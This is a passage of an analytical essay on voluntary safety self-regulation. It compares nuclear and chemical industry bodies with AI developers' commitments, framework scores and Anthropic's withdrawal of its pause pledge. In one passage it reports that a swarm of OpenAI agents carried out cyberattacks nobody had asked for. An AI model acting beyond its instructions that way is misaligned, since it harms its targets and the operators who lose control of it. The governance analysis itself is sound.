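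The role of competition is less clear. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, note that regulation limited competition between utilities, so a utility that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to one that spent less. But about half of American reactors were later sold to independent producers that sold power at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared reactors before and after these sales with reactors that were not sold, and found that safety improved. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), she explains that competition gave managers a reason to avoid safety incidents, presumably because a plant cannot sell power while its reactor is shut down.

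Hausman's result suggests that competition need not undermine safety when a company bears much of the cost of its own failures. It doesn't show whether direct competitors could have founded a body like INPO, since INPO and the NRC were already inspecting these plants before the sales. Wolak and Taylor also regard INPO as a success, but they are more worried about the new owners' incentives and think safety regulation may have to change in response.

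The two organisations also had different purposes. The chemical association's founders set it up to protect members from harmful regulation, and it could serve them by improving the industry's image whether or not pollution fell. Ellis told the oil spill commission that INPO "cannot act as an advocate for the nuclear power industry". The commission thought this separation from advocacy was important, so it advised against giving a similar role in oil drilling to the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry and had opposed stricter safety rules.

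King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier. The oil spill commission describes two cases in which the regulator left too much to the industry. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating coal ash while electric utilities had a voluntary plan for managing it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The commission chose these cases as warnings, so they don't show how often such arrangements fail. In both cases the regulator had stepped back, whereas the NRC kept inspecting the same plants as INPO.

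## How far AI developers have taken up voluntary safety commitments

The economists who studied Responsible Care could compare chemical companies' promises with a federal record of what their plants released. AI developers file no such record, so outsiders have to rely mostly on what the companies publish about themselves. Twenty companies have signed the main international set of safety commitments, and by December 2025 twelve of them had published the policy it requires. It is much harder to establish how many do what their policy says.

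### What companies signed in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In a three-page document, the companies promised to:

- have people attack their models to find dangerous abilities and behaviour, which the industry calls red-teaming
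- share information about risks with governments and with one another
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses they suit
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

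The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. But Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody had the job of checking whether they did. The July version also covered only models more powerful than the best then available, so, read literally, it didn't apply to a model that only matched the leading ones. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

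On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists the same eight subjects as the White House commitments, in the same order, as "current best practices". Each company also promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain how it would keep the risks below them, and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. Each was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Unlike the White House commitments, this gave outsiders a specific document to look for and a date to expect it.

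Sixteen companies signed at Seoul, including nine of the White House signatories. The others were xAI, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened. Chinese developers had also made similar commitments at home, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

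AI companies are still readily signing voluntary safety commitments. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the French president's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text was too weak. In December, several developers agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles" after two months of negotiation, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Counting the White House agreement of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have signed at least five such documents in less than three and a half years.

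### Which signatories have published a framework

METR's comparison of frontier safety frameworks covered three in its first edition, in August 2024, and twelve in both its March and December 2025 editions. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says companies announced more than half of these frameworks in 2025. Since METR's list had already reached twelve by March, about seven or more must have appeared in the first three months of that year, close to the summit deadline.

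The deadline apparently got companies to write their safety frameworks. It had little effect on those that missed it, because they faced no consequences and the next summit set no new deadline for the frameworks.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of two other signatories, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Any framework published since January 2026 is weaker evidence of voluntary uptake, because California now requires large frontier developers to publish one.

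By the end of 2025, nine of the eleven American signatories had published a safety framework, but only three of the nine from other countries (Cohere, G42 and Naver) had. None of the three Chinese signatories had done so, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes. American companies may feel more pressure to publish from journalists, researchers and rivals, while Chinese companies answer mainly to their own regulators. Some of the companies that hadn't published may also think they have nothing to report. The Seoul text applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and IBM and Samsung could say they don't make such models. However, the text contains no explicit exception to the promise to publish.

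### What the frameworks promise

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks:

| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the framework | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
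| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They are also the only ones with conditions for halting both deployment and development, although every signatory had accepted that it might have to halt either. Cohere's framework has no conditions for halting either one, and deals mainly with harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs rather than catastrophic risks.

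METR's table shows whether a framework mentions a subject, but a framework can do that without promising much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored the wording of the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

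Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores are unsurprising when researchers compare a young industry with nuclear power. But they also find that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Each of those practices is already in some competitor's framework, so it is hard to argue that they are impossible to promise.

The gap is widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that matched the best competitor on each governance criterion would score 75%, but the median score is 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Internal audit is already an established practice, so technical uncertainty can't explain this result.

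Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Outsiders can't predict what a company with such a framework will do, or show afterwards that it broke a commitment. Several frameworks measure a model's risk against what competitors' models already make possible. If every company does this, each release makes the next one look less dangerous, and standards across the industry can fall without any company breaking a commitment.

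### What sixteen companies could show by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues tested whether the companies that signed the White House commitments had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator was whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, such as employees who might steal model weights.

The researchers then searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024, including safety reports, blog posts and product policies. They ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

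The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, or four of the 30 indicators, though it had signed a year after the first group.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero for it, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence. A point doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

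The researchers also didn't accept a company's word that it had complied. Meta, for example, said that publishing material about its models met the commitment to share information. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting and required evidence that Meta had shared more. No one checked Responsible Care's self-assessments this way in the 1990s.

Unlike the studies of Responsible Care, this one doesn't compare signatories with companies that didn't sign, and it has no scores from before July 2023. It therefore can't show whether signing changed what companies did. A company that already tested its models and reported the results would have earned the same points without signing the White House commitments.

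Results varied widely between commitments. The table separates the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) from the other ten. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the individual scores that Wang and colleagues published.

| Commitment | All 16 | Forum members | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and similar labels | 92% | 100% | 88% |
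| Public reporting | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Sharing information | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 75% | 10% |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 44% | 0% |

The 17% for weight security comes from the paper's summary. Its results section gives 23%, but weight security ranks last with either figure. The figures differ because Palantir gets full marks in the detailed scores but zero in the text.

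### Grades for nine companies in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers fewer companies but uses more recent evidence, up to 3 June 2026. The institute gathered material on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. It used public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then each graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall grade is the average of its six area grades.

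| Company | Seoul commitments | Framework in June 2026 | Framework grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published, mostly in operation | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published, partly in operation | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Published, partly in operation | C | C |
| Meta | Signed | Published, mostly in operation | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | Signed | None | D− | D− |
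| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | None | D− | D− |
| xAI | Signed | Published, partly in operation | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | None | F | F |
| Mistral | Signed | None | F | F |

Signing the commitments without publishing a framework seems to have made no difference to a company's grade. Z.ai, which signed at Seoul, and Alibaba, which didn't, both received a D− for their frameworks. Mistral signed and DeepSeek didn't, and both received an F. The institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation, because none had published a framework for the reviewers to read.

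The column on frameworks in operation relies largely on companies' own statements, which the institute acknowledges it can't verify. Two years after the Seoul summit, the index listed only two of the seven signatories it covers, Anthropic and Meta, as having put most of their policies into practice.

Overall grades had also fallen since the previous edition in December 2025. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek received lower grades, and only Meta's improved. The reviewers criticised the leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause, but the overall grades also reflect matters outside the frameworks, such as military work and harm to chatbot users.

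Mistral objects to the whole approach. It told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Mistral publishes its models' weights, so the businesses that use them can add the safety controls they need. It also sees a danger in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

Some of the indicators are a poor fit for developers that give their weights away. These developers can't monitor every user or guard the weights from theft, and outsiders can examine their models more freely. But they could still publish a policy on which risks they test for before releasing the weights, and when they would withhold them. Meta published such a policy when it was releasing its models openly, and Mistral promised one at the Seoul summit.

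Axios also points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The choice of indicators reflects this. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Both count towards the information-sharing grade, so they affect the overall grades but not the framework grades.

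The framework grades are not fully independent of Stelling and colleagues' scores, though, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this area, while its own panel did the grading. Anthropic ranks first in both, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide.

### Which steps spread furthest, and why

Signing takes a company little effort and brings immediate publicity. Writing a framework takes more work, and following one may delay a product, so it makes sense that fewer companies take each further step. If burden and visibility explain this, companies should also be more likely to keep the individual promises that are easy and visible.

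The scores for public reporting are the best test, because any reporting a company has done is visible. All 16 White House signatories described what their models could do, which also helps to market them, but only five published safety evaluations, which take effort and may produce embarrassing results. Similarly, all 16 belonged to an information-sharing body, since they had all joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but Wang and colleagues credited only seven with belonging to a forum that passed on information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

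Weight security is both expensive and hidden from outsiders, so its low score fits the pattern, but we can't infer from it which of the two matters more. Companies may be protecting their weights well without disclosing how. The Future of Life Institute didn't try to grade weight security because companies so rarely disclose it. Still, Wang and colleagues found that each of the three measures they looked for had been documented by at least one company. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had each documented two, so companies can evidently disclose something about their security without making the weights easier to steal.

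Some results don't fit this pattern. None of the 16 companies earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, although that sounds cheap and good for publicity. The commitment is vague, and the researchers may have read it more strictly than the companies did. Eight companies scored nothing on rewards for reporting flaws, although people have to know about a reward scheme for it to work. Cost may have mattered more than visibility here, since the company pays for the reports and then has to fix the flaws.

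Another possible explanation is that the first companies to sign were more serious about safety. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, so the two-month difference can't explain much of the gap in scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better.

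Six of the seven early signers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, closer to the later group. This suggests that being a large frontier developer mattered more than signing early. But Inflection is only one company, and an unusual one, because Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024.

Poor fit between the commitments and the companies also explains some of the results. Wang and colleagues doubt that it made sense to ask companies that mostly don't develop models to improve the security of model weights. The ten companies outside the forum scored zero on that commitment and 17% on red-teaming, which lowers both overall averages. But weight security was also the lowest-scoring commitment among the six forum members, all of which train large models. Their average of 44% includes a zero for Meta, which published the weights of its main models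 and so had less to protect. Without Meta, the average would be 53%, still well below the other five's averages on most of the commitments.

Some scores were also higher because a commitment didn't fit the company. Eight of the 16 companies didn't make models that produce sound or images, so they got the watermarking points automatically. The other eight averaged 84% on watermarking, which was still higher than the overall average for any other commitment.

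Compatibility, as distinct from cost or publicity, may explain why the watermarking commitment spread furthest. Six of those eight companies sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains a common format for labelling where a picture or recording came from. A label is more useful when more cameras, editing programs and websites can read it, so watermarking, unlike weight security, is partly a compatibility standard.

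## Anthropic's pause commitment and its withdrawal

A promise to stop development could cost a frontier developer more than any other safety promise. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first to publish a policy built around such a promise, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company committed to pause the development and release of its models if their dangerous abilities outgrew its safeguards. It withdrew the commitment on 24 February 2026, arguing that such a promise made sense only if its competitors matched it.

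### The 2023 promise and its exception

The original policy used numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a given capability. ASL-3, for example, added protection against theft and misuse for models that could help people make biological weapons. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to wait. ASL-4 and higher levels were the most likely to force a long pause, but they were left largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) has since explained that it hoped to fill them in once it knew more.

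A footnote allowed an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, traces the exception's history. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. In October 2024 it widened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then press the US government to act.

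After this change, Anthropic could set aside its promise if any competitor was less careful than it was. Many people still thought the commitment was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

Anthropic revised other parts of the policy too. In the policy's first year, it finished one round of tests three days late and then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 into effect, it narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic (2026) gives reasons, such as the poor quality of rushed tests, and some of them are persuasive. But Anthropic wrote the standard itself and could change it without asking anyone outside the company.

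### Why Anthropic gave it up

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that the policy had partly worked. It had led the company to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and ASL-3 had proved practical to implement. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

The thresholds had worked less well. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials with people took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended.

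Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

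Anthropic's main stated reason for withdrawing the commitment was a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the rest continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the commitment before competition had forced it to either pause or break its promise.

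Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it at greater length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. He expected some readers to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", that is, making a commitment it couldn't later abandon. He replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

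Williams and Freund add to this case an argument about incentives inside the company. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has a reason not to declare it. The old promise could therefore make Anthropic's risk assessments less honest. Under the new policy, Anthropic can admit that a model is dangerous without having to stop, so it has less reason to avoid saying so.

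### Would a pause by one company help?

Anthropic argues that a developer that paused alone could leave the world less safe. This goes further than the earlier example of ten firms and a costly safety standard, in which a firm that adopts the standard alone still does the others some good. If Anthropic is right, keeping the promise would hurt the public as well as the company, and dropping it would not be selfish.

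This depends on rivals carrying on at much the same speed and being less careful than Anthropic. It also depends on Anthropic's safety research at the frontier doing more good than its competition with those rivals does harm. The company has commercial reasons to believe all of this, so evidence from somebody else would be useful, though the beliefs may still be true.

A pause might also have benefits that the argument leaves out. Williams and Freund think it would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted governments to address the collective action problem. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then explains why the company is going ahead anyway would be much easier to ignore. Some of the danger also comes from the developer's own model, so if Anthropic feared losing control of a system, not building it would remove that risk whatever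 its rivals did.

### What the policy requires now

The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. It now presents the stricter safeguards it thinks the world needs as recommendations for the whole industry. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and "not hard commitments".

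Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models already pose similar risks, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. When this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. Outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances, though the trust can request it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a review of one of its risk assessments by Claude, but this review isn't independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

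Since version 3.1, Anthropic has stated that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and that it would strongly consider doing so. Any company can say this, but a pause commitment is useful to outsiders because they know in advance when the company will stop.

### Three promises that depend on rivals

Some of the old commitment survives in an appendix, as three competitor-contingent commitments:

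| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, delaying until it can |
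| General upleveling | One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the overall rate of AI progress.

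The second promise comes closest to an assurance, which gives a rival confidence that others will adopt a standard if the rival does. A competitor might be willing to accept strict safeguards but fear that Anthropic would then skip them and overtake it. The promise addresses this fear. If every frontier developer made the same promise and the others believed it, no developer could gain by holding out while the rest complied, because its refusal would release them all.

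Such promises would turn the collective action problem into a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, one in which everyone has strong safeguards and one in which nobody does. They wouldn't move the industry from the bad outcome to the good one, because each developer would be waiting for evidence about all the others. The ten firms in the earlier example avoided this by signing a single agreement and having a reliable party check who had adopted. The promise is also fragile, because the word "every" means that a single careless developer anywhere in the world is enough to keep it from applying.

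Rivals gain much less from the promise about being in the lead. It ends when they catch up, whether or not they have safeguards, so it gives them no reason to adopt any. At most, they can expect Anthropic not to use a large lead to pull further ahead, which might make them slightly less desperate. The public would benefit most, because Anthropic would be spending time on safety when a delay harms it least.

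General upleveling is the only one of the three that applies to today's models. A company that introduces an inexpensive safeguard can expect Anthropic to try to copy it, so it may not bear the extra cost alone for long. This could spread better filters or monitoring through the industry, but it doesn't help spread measures that are valuable because they slow a company down.

### Why strong evidence about rivals is hard to get

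Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these scenarios applies. Its rivals' most capable models may be unreleased, and the first two promises also depend on what a rival will "soon" develop. Safeguards are also hard to observe. Developers disclose very little about how they protect their model weights, for example, and a company that wants to look responsible has a reason to exaggerate its safeguards. Antitrust worries may also discourage competitors from sharing their plans with one another.

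Anthropic's experience with its own models suggests that access alone wouldn't solve the problem. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it published version 3.0, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A company that is unsure about a model it built and can test freely is unlikely to get strong evidence about one it has never seen.

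Because evidence is scarce, the default is very important, and version 3.0 reversed it. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if competitors have strong ones or if it has a clear lead. The old promise still applied when Anthropic couldn't tell what its rivals were doing, but the new promises don't.

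Inspectors inside the companies could provide some of the missing evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's (Amodei, 2026). Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in some banks, and called this access the key step in making any commitment on the pace of development verifiable. Evaluators at Anthropic can show its rivals whether it keeps its commitments, but the rivals would need to admit evaluators too for Anthropic to learn the same about them.

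Knowing more about rivals isn't always safer, either. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between AI teams in which each team could go faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger increased when the teams knew more about one another's capabilities. For instance, a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. This is a problem for the promise about being in the lead, which requires information about rivals' capabilities. The promise about rivals' safety measures mostly requires information about whether their safeguards work.

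### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers had made their safeguards depend on what rivals did before Anthropic rewrote its policy. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

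Google DeepMind was less specific. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted something similar.

OpenAI's kind of clause can, in principle, support cooperation, because a developer has less to gain from loosening its safeguards first if it knows its rivals will follow. But this deters only developers that care what their rivals do. If one that doesn't care releases a dangerous model, the clause lets OpenAI relax its own safeguards, which may give other companies a reason to do the same. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, which limits how far it can go, but the least careful developer can still influence everyone's standards.

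Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the retreat of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from their pause pledges a "moving goalpost" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Such a retreat would follow from the collective action argument, but it would also occur if companies found their promises inconvenient and could plausibly blame competition.

### The dispute over the withdrawal

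Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later viewed it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and fall behind if it ever had to pause. It could keep the commitment and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the third option because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't follow. They also valued the new Risk Reports and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

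They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They suggested that Anthropic could have bound itself to less demanding commitments, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also argued that if collective action is the main obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Even supporters of such policies had long seen a need for regulation. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* had argued that voluntary action by companies wasn't enough, but that these policies would make effective regulation easier to introduce.

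Other critics were angrier. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, wrote that the policy had always been empty and that anyone who had believed in it should feel betrayed. Before the withdrawal, at least one contributor to the discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had doubted that the policy strictly required a pause or that Anthropic would in practice wait for sufficient safeguards.

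These complaints partly conflict. If the promise was always empty, withdrawing it did little direct harm, and Williams and Freund were less worried for this reason. But Anthropic lost trust, which its new promises also depend on. A rival deciding whether to rely on a commitment that depends on what competitors do will remember that Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment. On the other hand, a conditional promise may be more believable than an unconditional one, because it commits the company to less.

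The criticism became much more public in November 2026, around the time of Anthropic's stock market debut. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Days later, when the shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build more capable successors. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with Anthropic in the preceding months, and some of them argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Restoring the 2023 commitment would not have satisfied the protesters, because it allowed development to resume once the safeguards were ready.

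Anthropic's broader defence is what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that careful practices are possible and others copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few did so, those companies took more interest in the practices. Some safety measures can therefore help a developer recruit, much as a good reputation might benefit a toy manufacturer, and this private benefit weakens the collective action problem.

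Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example pulls its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's practices fall far short, and for anyone who agrees, the first race does not make up for the second. Recruitment also seems more likely to spread a practice that employees like than one that makes their employer fall behind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that the company proposing a slower pace was the one winning the race.

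### Support for a pause if others join

By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that this support was heavily conditional. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would all have to stop at the same time on the same verifiable terms. Nobody had defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

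The institute also objects that no company committed to move first. The theory is more favorable to the companies on this point, because a conditional promise is a sensible response to a collective action problem. But the ten firms in the example had an agreement to sign. A company that supports a pause without saying what would trigger it hasn't made an offer a rival could accept, so it can safely express support even if it never expects to pause.

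In November 2026, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wanted companies to slow down instead, and said that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had studied this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), well before any developer had a frontier safety framework. They argued that competition can lead companies to invest too little in safety even when all of them would prefer a more careful industry. But they didn't think this was inevitable, because the outcome depends on how much each company gains or loses in each case. They named five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

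- high trust, or confidence that the others will cooperate
- shared upside, meaning that everyone gains a lot if all cooperate
- low exposure, or little to lose by cooperating when another company doesn't
- low advantage, or little to gain by defecting while others cooperate
- shared downside, meaning that everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

Frontier developers partly meet the last condition. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. Nuclear utilities drew the same lesson from Three Mile Island. But the utilities rarely took customers from one another, whereas an AI developer that slows down alone gives its rivals a considerable advantage.

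In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights. No incident forced the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve the next. Amodei suggested that a law might require a wait of something like 60 to 90 days.

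Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. A single morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors didn't expect a short delay to harm the company much. A six-week delay is also a much smaller commitment than the open-ended pause that the 2023 policy could have required. Anthropic, which alone will judge its progress, said it might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

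## Laws and dated pledges for AI developers, 2025 to 2026

California's SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026. The law lets the state fine a large frontier developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. Anthropic could still rewrite its framework, because the law only requires a developer that does so to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

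New York, Illinois and the European Union have also made parts of this voluntary practice a legal duty. Six companies have given the White House a pledge that includes dates but is not legally binding.

### California's SB 53

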